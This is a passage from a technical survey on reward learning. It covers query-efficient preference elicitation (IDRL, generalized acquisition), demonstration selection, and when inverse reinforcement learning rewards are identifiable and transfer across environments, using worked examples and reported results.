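Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error of the estimate exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen tolerance ε. The proof requires that at least one reward satisfies all the feedback by some margin. Their bound on the number of trajectories needed grows with the fifth power of the episode length and with 1/ε², so doubling the episode length multiplies it by 32 and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 4. Because this is an upper bound, Rob-ReL may need far fewer trajectories in practice.

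The only experiment is the road example from the previous section. Rob-ReL's estimate of Alice's preference was off by 0.19, much less than the worst case it reported. The search took a few seconds on a laptop, and a brute-force check of a grid of rewards gave similar results. But the reward had only three unknown values, and the researchers generated all six pieces of feedback to be consistent with it. The experiment confirms that the calculation works on a small problem, but gives little evidence of how informative real people's feedback would be.

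In this experiment, choosing the midpoint instead of an arbitrary candidate halved the worst-case error. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the minimax choice can never reduce it by more than half when the loss behaves like an ordinary distance. Regret doesn't behave like one, which is why the minimax choice could cut the worst-case loss from 1 to 0 in the earlier example of an expert who always picks a.

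All these guarantees assume that the true reward is in the feasible set, which it may not be if the assumptions about the feedback are wrong. Suppose an expert in the running example always picks b out of caution. If we assume that the expert is optimal, the minimax choice is b and the reported uninformativeness is 0, although the true loss is 0.4. If we assume only that the expert is within 0.5 of the best, the reported uninformativeness can be as high as 0.5, but it is at least as large as the true loss. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that a stronger assumption lowers the measurable error but raises the risk of error that can't be measured.

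## Collecting data when only one task matters

When a reward will serve a single task, a question is worth asking only if its answer could change what the agent does. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can make only four moves, walls block some routes, and it doesn't know how much the person likes each of four foods: a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be best. The robot would collect the cherry but not the pear on either route, so it needs ratings only of the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods.

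### Information Directed Reward Learning

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, IDRL, keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible rewards. It then repeats four steps.

1. Draw several rewards at random from the belief and find a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Pick the two candidates whose difference in expected return is the most uncertain.
3. Choose the question whose answer should give the most information about that difference.
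4. Put the question to the person and update the belief.

When the questions run out, the agent optimises the average reward under the final belief.

Asking directly which policy is optimal would require a probability for every possible policy, which is too much to compute. It would also use questions to choose between policies that are almost equally good.

If f₁(s) and f₂(s) are the discounted frequencies with which the two candidates visit state s, the difference in their expected returns is the sum over all states of

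(f₁(s) − f₂(s)) · r(s).

States that both policies visit equally often drop out, as the cherry did.

Suppose the agent in the running example can choose only between a and b. The difference in their values is ½r(g) + ½r(h) − r(m). If the beliefs about the rewards are independent normal distributions with variance 1, this difference has variance ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5. For normal beliefs, the most informative question leaves the least variance in this difference. The table assumes that the person answers exactly.

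| Question | Variance left in the difference |
|---|---|
| How good is m? | 0.5 |
| How good is the gamble a as a whole? | 1 |
| How good is g? | 1.25 |
| How good is h? | 1.25 |
| How good is n? | 1.5 |

With IDRL, the agent would first ask about m and then about the gamble, which brings the variance to 0. These two answers are enough for it to choose, and it never learns how g compares with h.

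These calculations are exact when the belief is a Gaussian process (a normal distribution over whole functions) and each answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus normal noise. For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues train a neural network on comparisons of short clips and approximate the uncertainty in its last layer with a normal distribution.

### Fewer questions, more computing

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with answers simulated from a reward that the learner couldn't see. In one test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the learner could ask for ratings of 20 clips. The table shows the regret of the resulting policies for two robot bodies.

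| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Questions most informative about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Questions likely to find a higher reward | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Questions chosen to learn the whole reward did no better than random ones. They covered the entire corridor, whereas IDRL first asked about the area near the robot's starting position and moved on to other areas as its policy improved. IDRL's policies were much better even though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

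IDRL took about 40 hours of computing time with full updates, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the other methods, because it has to keep finding new policies. Updating the candidate policies only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant.

IDRL helped less in other tests. In a simple driving simulator, it was only slightly better than asking the most informative questions about the reward. On eight standard control tasks, with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average, but the results varied by task. It did clearly better on some, such as a hopping robot, and worse than asking random questions on a few, such as a running "half-cheetah". The savings should be largest when most of the environment doesn't affect the best policy and a person's time costs more than a computer's.

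### Choosing what the reward has to get right

IDRL is designed to find a good policy. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose the goal by supplying an alignment measure f(R, R′), which is high when two rewards agree in the way that matters for the intended use.

The learner can't compare its reward with the true one, so it compares pairs of rewards drawn from its own belief. If all the plausible rewards agree with one another, they should also agree with the true reward, provided that it is among them. The best next question is the one that maximises

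E[f(R, R′)],

where the average is over the possible answers and over pairs R and R′ drawn from the belief after each answer. Ellis and colleagues simplify the calculation by drawing rewards from the current belief and weighting each pair by the probability that both rewards would produce a given answer. The learner then doesn't need a new sample for every answer it might get.

Suppose a is known to be worth 1, b is worth either 0.6 or 1.4, and c is worth 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with all eight combinations equally likely. The learner can request an exact rating of b or of c. Rating c gives two bits of information and rating b gives one, so a learner meant to identify the whole reward requests the rating of c. The next table shows, for two possible aims, how likely two random draws from the learner's belief are to disagree.

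| Aim | Before asking | After rating b | After rating c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same optimal action | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Same policy ordering | 7/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Someone who needs just the optimal action should ask only about b, while someone who needs the whole ordering should ask about c first and then b.

Ellis and colleagues tried three alignment measures. The first, log-likelihood, measures how well one reward predicts the choices that another would favour. The second, EPIC, is a distance between rewards from Gleave and colleagues that ignores positive scaling and potential shaping. The third, the ρ-projection, converts each reward into softened choice probabilities over a fixed list of trajectories and compares those probabilities. The ρ-projection is sensitive to scaling, as a softened policy is.

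In all three experiments, the learner asked questions in one domain, but the designer wanted a reward for another. The baseline chose questions to maximise information about the reward's parameters. Simulated people answered the questions, following the true reward about 95% of the time.

- **Synthetic.** Each trajectory had 15 features, and the reward was a weighted sum of them. In the target domain, ten of the features took values close to −1 or 1 instead of following a normal distribution. Over 50 random rewards, the log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions both beat the baseline, and each scored highest on its own measure.
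- **Assistive robot.** A robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient. The questions showed one make of arm, a Sawyer, but the reward was for another, a Jaco. All three versions beat the baseline on all three measures.
- **Language.** The questions compared comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary advice, and the test used a philosophy forum. The comments were real, but the "people" were 50 random sets of weights on features such as readability, sentiment and relevance. Both versions tested beat the baseline. With more questions, the log-likelihood version won even on the ρ-projection measure, contrary to the idea that one should always optimise the measure one cares about. Ellis and colleagues suspect that choosing questions one at a time may be responsible.

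The method measures agreement on trajectories from the target domain, so resolving differences that don't matter there doesn't improve a question's score. The reported improvements over the baseline are as high as 85%. A designer who knows where the reward will be used can therefore ask fewer questions by defining equivalence for that domain.

However, the baseline had no information about the target domain, so these experiments can't show how much of the gain came from that information rather than from requiring a looser equivalence. The transfer was also fairly easy, because the same features determined the reward in both domains and the spoon's ideal position didn't depend on the arm. Choosing better questions can't help when no available question distinguishes the rewards that matter in the new domain.

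### Demonstrations as half-spaces

A teacher can choose demonstrations on the same principle. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a task. They assume the reward of a state is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w.

Let μ(s, a) be the list of discounted feature totals that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows the teacher's policy. The value of a is w · μ(s, a), so a is at least as good as another action b when

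w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

This inequality confines w to a half-space, one side of a plane through the origin. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that a policy is optimal exactly when w satisfies such an inequality for every state and every alternative action. Brown and Niekum call the set of all w that satisfy these inequalities the policy's behavioural equivalence class. Unlike Amin and Singh's behavioural equivalence, it concerns a single task. The class is the intersection of the half-spaces, and a demonstration reveals the half-spaces for the states it passes through.

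Their example is a grid with two rows of three cells. The exit is at the top left, the top middle cell is grey, and all the other cells, including the exit, are white. Each white cell gives a reward of w₀, the grey cell gives w₁, and the discount rate is 0.9. From the top right, the teacher walks around the grey cell along the bottom row. This shows that

(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)w₀ ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀,

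which simplifies to w₁ ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ = 2.539w₀. The teacher also heads for the exit instead of lingering, so w₀ ≤ 0. Every other comparison follows from these two, so they define the whole class, and one demonstration from the top right reveals both.

A demonstration from the bottom middle is less useful. The teacher goes left and then up, although an equally short route leads through the grey cell. This shows only that w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ w₀.

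Suppose the true weights are w₀ = −1 and w₁ = −3. A learner that has seen only the demonstration from the bottom middle might choose −1 and −2. From the top right, it would go through the grey cell and get a true return of −4.51 instead of −4.10, a regret of 0.41. The demonstration from the top right rules out w₁ = −2, because w₁ has to be at most −2.539 when w₀ is −1.

Some weights on the boundary of the class can give nonzero regret, although Brown and Niekum state that any weights in the class give zero regret unless the reward is the same in every state. For example, weights of 0 and −1 satisfy both inequalities, but an agent that optimises them can stay in a white cell forever. Starting from the top right, it would then get a true return of −10. A learner can avoid this by requiring the inequalities to hold by some margin.

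### The smallest sufficient set

Finding the smallest set of demonstrations is a covering problem. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, SCOT, first works out the inequalities for the optimal policy and uses linear programming to remove those that follow from the others. It then lists the inequalities that each possible demonstration would reveal, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most inequalities not yet covered.

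This greedy rule doesn't always find the smallest set of demonstrations, but for any fixed number of them, it covers at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many inequalities as the best choice.

They compared SCOT with an older algorithm that picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of the remaining weights. The table gives averages over 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features.

| Algorithm | State–action pairs shown | Regret | Wrong actions | Time |
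|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume-based, most accurate setting | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The older algorithm stops too early when the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in one state. The demonstrations imply that the two actions have equal value, so the remaining weights lie in a flat slice of the space. This slice has zero volume, even when it contains many different rewards.

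SCOT requires the optimal policy in advance, so a learner can't use it to choose its own questions. It is useful to teachers and for estimating the fewest demonstrations a learner could need.

### Policy-directed questions since 2025

Recent work supports the basic idea but shows that its value varies with the task. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing where an imperfect expert should give the next demonstration. One is meant to gain information about the reward, and the other about the current policy's regret.

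On a 10 × 10 grid with only two starting states, the regret-directed method reached zero regret within 50 single-action demonstrations and clearly beat the reward-directed method, but only when it gave more weight to states that the policy visits often. Without this weighting, the two methods performed about equally well. They also performed similarly on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, so every state mattered.

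Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations that the unweighted method needs, the first such guarantee for experts who make mistakes. The bound is very loose. It exceeds a trillion demonstrations for a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, a discount rate of 0.9, an expert with β = 4, and a 90% chance of regret below 0.1.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses comparisons from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The method trains several reward models and a value function for each, then requests a comparison of the two trajectories whose estimated difference in value varies most across the value functions. The paper reports an average score of 65.3 across ten simulated robot-arm tasks with ten comparisons per task, although the individual scores average 67.3. IDRL scored 57.0, and three other methods scored between 25 and 31. The gap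 was smaller on six maze tasks, where OPRIDE scored 56.8 and IDRL scored 52.8.

IDRL also aims at differences between policies, although Yang and colleagues describe it as aiming at the reward function. Their method may outperform IDRL partly because of a second component, which uses a lower discount rate where the value estimates disagree. A separate test holds this component fixed and changes only how the questions are chosen. Over seven tasks, the scores average 58 for random questions, 57 for questions on which the reward models disagree, and 83 for questions on which the value functions disagree.

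Other methods keep questions relevant with less work. *SENIOR* (2025) describes an earlier method, QPA, that draws its questions from the agent's recent experience, so they concern the current policy's behavior. *STAIR* (2025) addresses tasks with several stages, such as reaching for an object and then moving it. It compares clips from the same stage, because comparing clips from different stages gives little information about which action to take in either.

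In *LEMUR* (2026), asking about the most uncertain pairs of clips was only modestly better than asking about random pairs, and clip length mattered much more. That test chose pairs by uncertainty, not by their effect on the policy, so it doesn't contradict the results of Yang and colleagues. But it suggests trying longer clips before building a complicated selection method.

Two other papers address the difficulty of computing good questions. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use randomised exploration, with guarantees on regret, and choose comparisons in batches so that several people can answer at once. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reduces the computation needed to maintain a belief over a neural reward model by tracking uncertainty along only a few directions in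 its parameter space.

### What stays unknown

Every method that saves questions in this way leaves parts of the reward unknown, and the finished reward model doesn't show which parts. In the example with m and the gamble, the data show that g and h average 1. If the initial belief was the same for both, with a mean of 0, the final reward is 1 for each. The equal split comes entirely from the initial belief, even though both values look measured, so the reward can fail if a's chance of reaching g changes.

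The grid has the same weakness. The demonstration from the top right is consistent with both a grey weight of −3 and one of −5. If a rebuilt path adds two white cells to the detour, the agent should cut through the grey cell, but a learner that settled on −5 will keep going around and lose 0.71.

Even in the original task, IDRL can make mistakes if its belief is overconfident. The best policy may never appear among the candidates, and the algorithm will then not favor the queries that would reveal it.

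Anyone who collects data this way should therefore store the final belief and the list of questions with the reward model, so that later users can see which values have evidence behind them. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises, and suggest choosing questions for a distribution of environments. *CRED* (2026) also chooses the environment in which to ask each question.

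## Collecting data when the reward must transfer

A rater who compares trajectories can show directly that g is better than h, but a learner can't infer this from demonstrations in one environment, however many it sees. To learn a transferable reward from demonstrations, the learner has to see experts act under several dynamics or discount rates, or assume more about the form of the reward.

### Rewards that ignore the next state

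Restricting the reward to the form R(s, a) rules out successor redistribution but not potential shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much freedom is left when the expert follows an entropy-regularised policy π. For any function V of the states, exactly one reward makes π optimal and has V as its soft value function:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(S′)].

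The policy therefore leaves one number undetermined for each state. Cao and colleagues note that many existing methods in effect treat V as constant, which amounts to assuming that the expert considers only the next reward.

Two choices of V give rewards that differ by potential shaping, with the expectation taken under the expert's dynamics. That expectation becomes part of the number R(s, a) and doesn't update when the dynamics change. Shaping under the first dynamics adds γE₁[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s), but harmless shaping under the second would add γE₂[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s). The learned reward is therefore wrong by

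γ(E₁[Φ(S′)] − E₂[Φ(S′)]).

This explains the earlier example with delayed rewards, where the faulty reward paid 0 from g and 2 from h on the last step instead of 2 and 0. It is the true reward shaped with Φ(g) = 2, Φ(h) = −2 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, without discounting. The shaping adds nothing to a while g and h are equally likely. But when a reaches g with probability 0.9, the average potential is 1.6, so the learned value of a is too low by 1.6. (In the examples below, the reward of 0.6 from m also arrives one step late.)

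### Experts in two environments

A second expert can expose this error. Suppose both experts have the true reward and β = 1, but a reaches g half the time for the first and 90% of the time for the second. The first expert picks a about 1.5 times as often as b, and the second picks it 3.3 times as often. The faulty reward predicts ratios of 1.5 and 0.67. The log-ratio rises by 0.8 when the probability of g rises by 0.4, so the reward from g must be 0.8/0.4 = 2 higher than that from h.

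Every reward that fits both experts now gives the right value for a at any probability of g. But the two experts don't determine the whole reward. A learned reward could assign 5 to taking b and −4.4 to the last step from m and fit both experts, because the total is still 0.6. If the transitions later change so that a leads to m 10% of the time and otherwise to g or h with equal probability, a's true value is 0.96 but its learned value is 0.46. The agent then picks b, which is worth 0.6, and loses 0.36.

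Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant from one policy in each of two sufficiently different environments, or from two policies with different discount rates. Their test for whether the environments differ enough is hard to apply, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) reduce it to a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

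The two experts share one reward, so the formula above must give the same R(s, a) for both:

(1/β) log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(S′)] = (1/β) log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(S′)].

There is one such equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the |S| values of V₁ and the |S| values of V₂. Adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy, so at most 2|S| − 1 of the equations can be independent. The experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when they reach this maximum. In symbols, let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a, and let I be the identity matrix. Form the block

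[I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)]

for each action and stack the blocks on top of one another. The rank of the resulting matrix, which is its number of independent rows, must be 2|S| − 1.

Suppose a robot can stay or move between two rooms, with γ = 0.9. If moving always works in the first environment but only half the time in the second, the rank is 3. This equals 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states (here, two rooms), so the reward is known up to a constant. If the two environments are identical, the rank is only 2, which is too low. When no pair of experts is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, adding a third can help, and the rank must then be 3|S| − 1.

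When only the discount rate differs, whether the reward can be determined depends on how the actions in the shared environment affect the next state. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when only constant functions of the state have, in each state, the same expected next value for every action.

Some parts of a reward can't be learned from any number of experts. If a variable such as the weather evolves independently of the agent and all other variables, Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be determined even up to a constant. For instance, a bonus for sunny days would raise the return of every policy by the same amount. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't influence the variable. But suppose a shop learns a reward for managing its stock while customer demand varies on its own, and later starts to set prices as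 well. Its decisions can now affect demand, and the learned reward for high demand could have any value.

Because of such cases, Rolland and colleagues consider a weaker requirement. They give a condition under which any reward that fits two experts also yields an optimal policy in a particular third environment, as in the example where only the probability of g changes. They warn that the rank is very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. Two estimates of the same environment will differ slightly and could pass the rank test by accident, so the paper provides a separate condition for estimated dynamics.

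### How different the environments have to be

The rank condition also assumes that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the condition can't guarantee transfer when the learner has only demonstrations. The paper measures how much two environments differ using principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional subspaces.

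In each environment, the changes to R(s, a) that leave the expert's policy unchanged form a linear subspace. The first principal angle between two such subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between two directions that are each orthogonal to the one already chosen from the same subspace. The first angle is always 0, because adding a constant to the reward leaves the expert's policy unchanged in both environments. If the second is also 0, some other change leaves both policies unchanged too. The rank condition therefore requires only that the second angle be above 0, but its size measures how much the environments differ.

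The table applies this to the two rooms. Moving always works in the first environment. The last column shows the error in the learned reward for moving if Φ is 1 in one room and −1 in the other.

| Chance that moving works in the second environment | Second principal angle | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3° | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 2.7° | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 16.6° | 1.62 |

A learner given exact policies could detect the error from any of the last three environments. But with only a few dozen demonstrations, it could easily miss an error of 0.18, and the same mistake would be nine times as large in an environment where moving works 10% of the time.

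Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a reward learned from at least two experts transfers to any dynamics if the experts' dynamics differ enough. They also give a sufficient condition for a reward learned from a single expert, but it covers only transfer to small changes in that expert's dynamics.

### Tasks that the learner designs

A learner that can design its own tasks needs few demonstrations. In a protocol from Amin and colleagues, the human has an unknown reward between −1 and 1 for each state, except for one reference state, whose reward is 0. From every other state, the human can either stay forever or move to the reference state and stay there. The learner adds a known task reward to each state and watches what the human does.

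Suppose the human's reward for a state is 0.6. With no task reward, the human stays, so the reward is at least 0. With a task reward of −0.5, the human still stays, and with −0.75 the human leaves, so the reward is between 0.5 and 0.75. Each task halves the range, and because one demonstration covers all the states, seven tasks narrow every range from 2 to about 0.016. The number of tasks needed depends on the required precision, not on the number of states. The known task rewards also fix the scale of the human's reward, which demonstrations from optimal experts would not otherwise determine.

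If someone else picks the tasks, the learner may never see the informative ones, so Amin and colleagues aim to limit the number of mistakes it makes. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains every plausible reward and acts on the reward at its centre. Each time the human corrects a mistake, the algorithm discards the half of the ellipsoid that is inconsistent with the correction and encloses the rest in a new ellipsoid. For 11 states and a tolerated loss of 0.1 per task, they prove that the algorithm makes at most about 1,065 mistakes. They also prove that in the worst case the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to the number of states.

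Most people who collect demonstrations can choose from only a limited set of environments. Amin and Singh (2016) considered this case and showed that choosing the most informative environment at each step performs within logarithmic factors of the best possible strategy.

### Active choice among available environments

A robotics lab can easily change the mass or friction of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which environments such a lab should collect demonstrations in. In each round, their learner picks an environment from a fixed list and sees m trajectories from an entropy-regularised expert whose β it knows. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner estimates the weights. It tries to minimise the largest regret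 over the listed environments, where the return includes the expert's bonus for randomness.

For each environment, a matrix measures how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in the weights. The response is zero for changes that the environment can't reveal, such as potential shaping. The algorithm has two phases.

1. In the warm-up, the learner goes through the list in rotation. It needs a rough estimate of the reward first, because how much an environment reveals depends on how the expert behaves there.
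2. In the active phase, the learner picks the environment with the largest information gain. This is high when behaviour in that environment depends on weights about which the earlier demonstrations revealed little. After each round, the learner estimates the reward again.

Suppose the reward has two weights. Each demonstration in environment A gives 10 units of information about the first weight and 0.1 about the second, while each demonstration in environment B gives 1 unit about the second and none about the first. After ten demonstrations in A, the totals are 100 and 1. Another demonstration in A would increase each total by 10%, but one in B would double the second, so the learner picks B.

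Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the regret in every listed environment is at most of the order of

d⋆ · d_U / (nm),

with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors. Here nm is the total number of trajectories, d_U is the number of independent directions in the weights that the listed environments can reveal together, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The result requires that the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds and that m isn't too large. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up, whereas in the bound for plain rotation it takes the place of d_U.

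For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term, a bias that doesn't shrink with more demonstrations and that only a better list can remove. It depends on how strongly behaviour in the new environment responds to directions that no listed environment reveals. In the delayed-rewards example, if a leads only to g or h in every listed environment, this bias affects an environment where a can lead to m.

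Villin and colleagues tested the method on lists of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. When the environments on a list were equivalent, meaning that rewards transferred perfectly between them, all methods did about equally well, including those that copied the expert's policy. The methods differed when the lists were diverse. The table shows the worst regret, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. In the "uniform" lists, transfer was about equally weak between every pair of environments, while in the "arbitrary" lists some pairs were much closer than others.

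| Method | Uniform | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Adversarial imitation in one environment (GAIL) | 26.62 | 96.06 |

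Environment design, an earlier method by Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, targets environments where the current reward estimate is expected to do worst. RIME learns a single policy from experts in several environments.

On the uniform lists, most of the improvement came from using several environments. Rotation cut the regret from 18.18 to 3.15, and active choice lowered it only slightly further, to 2.86. Active choice mattered more on the arbitrary lists, where its regret was about a third lower than rotation's. In both columns, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a copied policy. This seems to conflict with the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies, but it fits the theory, because the data did not determine what the reward should be in other environments.

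The theory explains the gain from active choice less well. With 20 states and 5 actions, d_U is at least 80 if the expert can reach every state, but there were only ten environments, so rotation has the better proven bound. The guarantee for active choice also depends on the warm-up, yet the method did slightly better without it. Villin and colleagues think the required warm-up is too cautious.

In a second test, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes with 49 states, three goals and the same rewards. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the regret that rotation reached with 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60. The algorithm often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in them, which showed that all the reachable cells had the same reward.

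These environments are small enough to solve exactly, and each state and action had its own weight. The experts were simulated policies that followed the assumed model with the right β. Nobody has yet tested the method with human demonstrators, with neural reward models or in environments too large to solve exactly. An extension of the theory covers experts who deviate from the model, but it adds an error proportional to how suboptimal they are. Large lists of environments would also require a lot of computation, because the learner has to compute an optimal policy for every environment it uses.

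### When the new environment is known

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the reward has to work in only one new environment and the learner already has data from it. The learner has expert demonstrations from a source environment and, from the target environment, records of which states followed which actions. The target may have different dynamics, a different discount rate and a different β.

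One source environment still leaves V undetermined, so Hao and colleagues fix it with an anchor, which is an assumption that in every state the reward for one action, or the average reward under some fixed policy, is known. The anchor takes the place of a second environment. If the assumption is wrong, the learned reward differs from the true one by shaping under the source dynamics, and the error described at the start of this section carries over to the target.

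The obvious method first estimates the reward and then plans with it, so any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. Hao and colleagues solve both problems together. In a simplified case, the source equation is q = 0.1 + 0.9q, whose solution is 1, and the first stage stops at q = 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.91, so the equation is off by 0.01. Dividing this by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.1, the amount missing from q. The joint method includes this kind of correction, which removes the main effect of an unfinished first stage. It can't correct for errors in the estimated source dynamics. With unlimited data, both methods give the same answer.

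They compared the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest of three temperatures, the joint method cut the average squared error in the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. But regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the method mostly improved predictions of how well a treatment policy would do and barely improved the choice of policy.

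A variant that starts from the two-stage solution and learns a correction also reached a regret of 0.168. Its squared error in the reward was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the two-stage method. A reward that is less accurate overall can therefore be slightly more useful for one known target.

### Assuming more about the reward

Instead of using more environments, one can make a stronger assumption about what the reward depends on. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features leaves fewer possible rewards, and Rolland and colleagues give a version of the rank condition for this case. If no combination of the features produces a constant reward, the experts' behavior can determine the reward exactly.

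An influential early assumption was that the reward depends only on the state. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if both the true and the learned rewards have this form, one environment is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided that its dynamics satisfy a "decomposability" condition that links every state with every other. They also argued that a reward that transfers to all dynamics must depend only on the state. (Potential shaping with a fixed discount rate is an exception.)

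Later work found problems with the decomposability condition. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases that satisfy it but still leave more than a constant unknown. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises it as too restrictive and hard to verify. Both papers replace it with

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states, and the second argues that large environments naturally satisfy this when the discount rate is close to 1.

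This can't be sufficient unless something else ensures that the actions differ. Suppose there are two states, and both actions lead to either state with probability ½. The rank is 1, as required, but the expert's choices make no difference and reveal nothing about the reward. Cao and colleagues' condition handles this case correctly. For a reward that depends only on the state, one expert is enough exactly when the environment passes the test given above for two discount rates. The example with delayed rewards fails that test, because a function that is 1 at g, −1 at h and 0 elsewhere has an expected next value of 0 for a, b and c. The true and faulty rewards in that example both depend only on the state, but they can't be told apart while g and h are equally likely.

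Requiring the reward to depend only on the state also excludes true rewards that depend on the action, such as a penalty for using the battery. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, make a different kind of assumption, for rewards that can change over time. For example, an animal might explore, then look for water and then go home. Even more rewards fit a given policy when the reward can change at every step, so they look for the simplest one that fits, in one of two senses.

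- **Few changes.** The reward stays constant for long stretches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extends each stretch for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, and then starts a new one. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes.
- **Few features.** The reward at every step is a mixture of the same few unknown features. If each step's reward is a column of a matrix, the matrix then has a low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of its singular values, a standard substitute.

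They learned a reward of the second kind on an open 5 × 5 grid and used it on two altered grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave. The table shows the log-likelihood of the true optimal policy's trajectories under each policy, so higher is better.

| Policy | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| From the reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
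| Copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| From an earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| From a standard method with a fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The assumption was true of this task, whose real reward had two features. The two older methods learned rewards that depended only on the state, as the real reward did, but both did worse than the copied policy on the grid with barriers.

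Every reward-learning method in this comparison received the exact policy from the open grid, which is much more informative than demonstrations. In a separate test of the first assumption, the true reward changed five times. The algorithm found about one of these changes with 200,000 trajectories and needed 8 million to find all five at the right times.

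## Reward models for language models: what each use tolerates

When a reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt, the response ends the episode. There is no random next state, so successor redistribution has no effect. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that potential shaping just adds the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt, though this number can differ between prompts. How people use the scores therefore matters most for language models.

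| Use | Harmless changes |
|---|---|
| Keeping the best of n responses | Any increasing transformation, which can differ between prompts |
| Training with a KL penalty of fixed weight | Adding a number that depends only on the prompt |
| Group-normalised training, such as GRPO | Adding a number and multiplying by a positive number, both of which can differ between prompts |
| Adding the scores to another reward | Adding a number that depends only on the prompt |
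| Keeping the top-scoring responses across all prompts | Any increasing transformation that is the same for all prompts |

### Keeping the best of n responses

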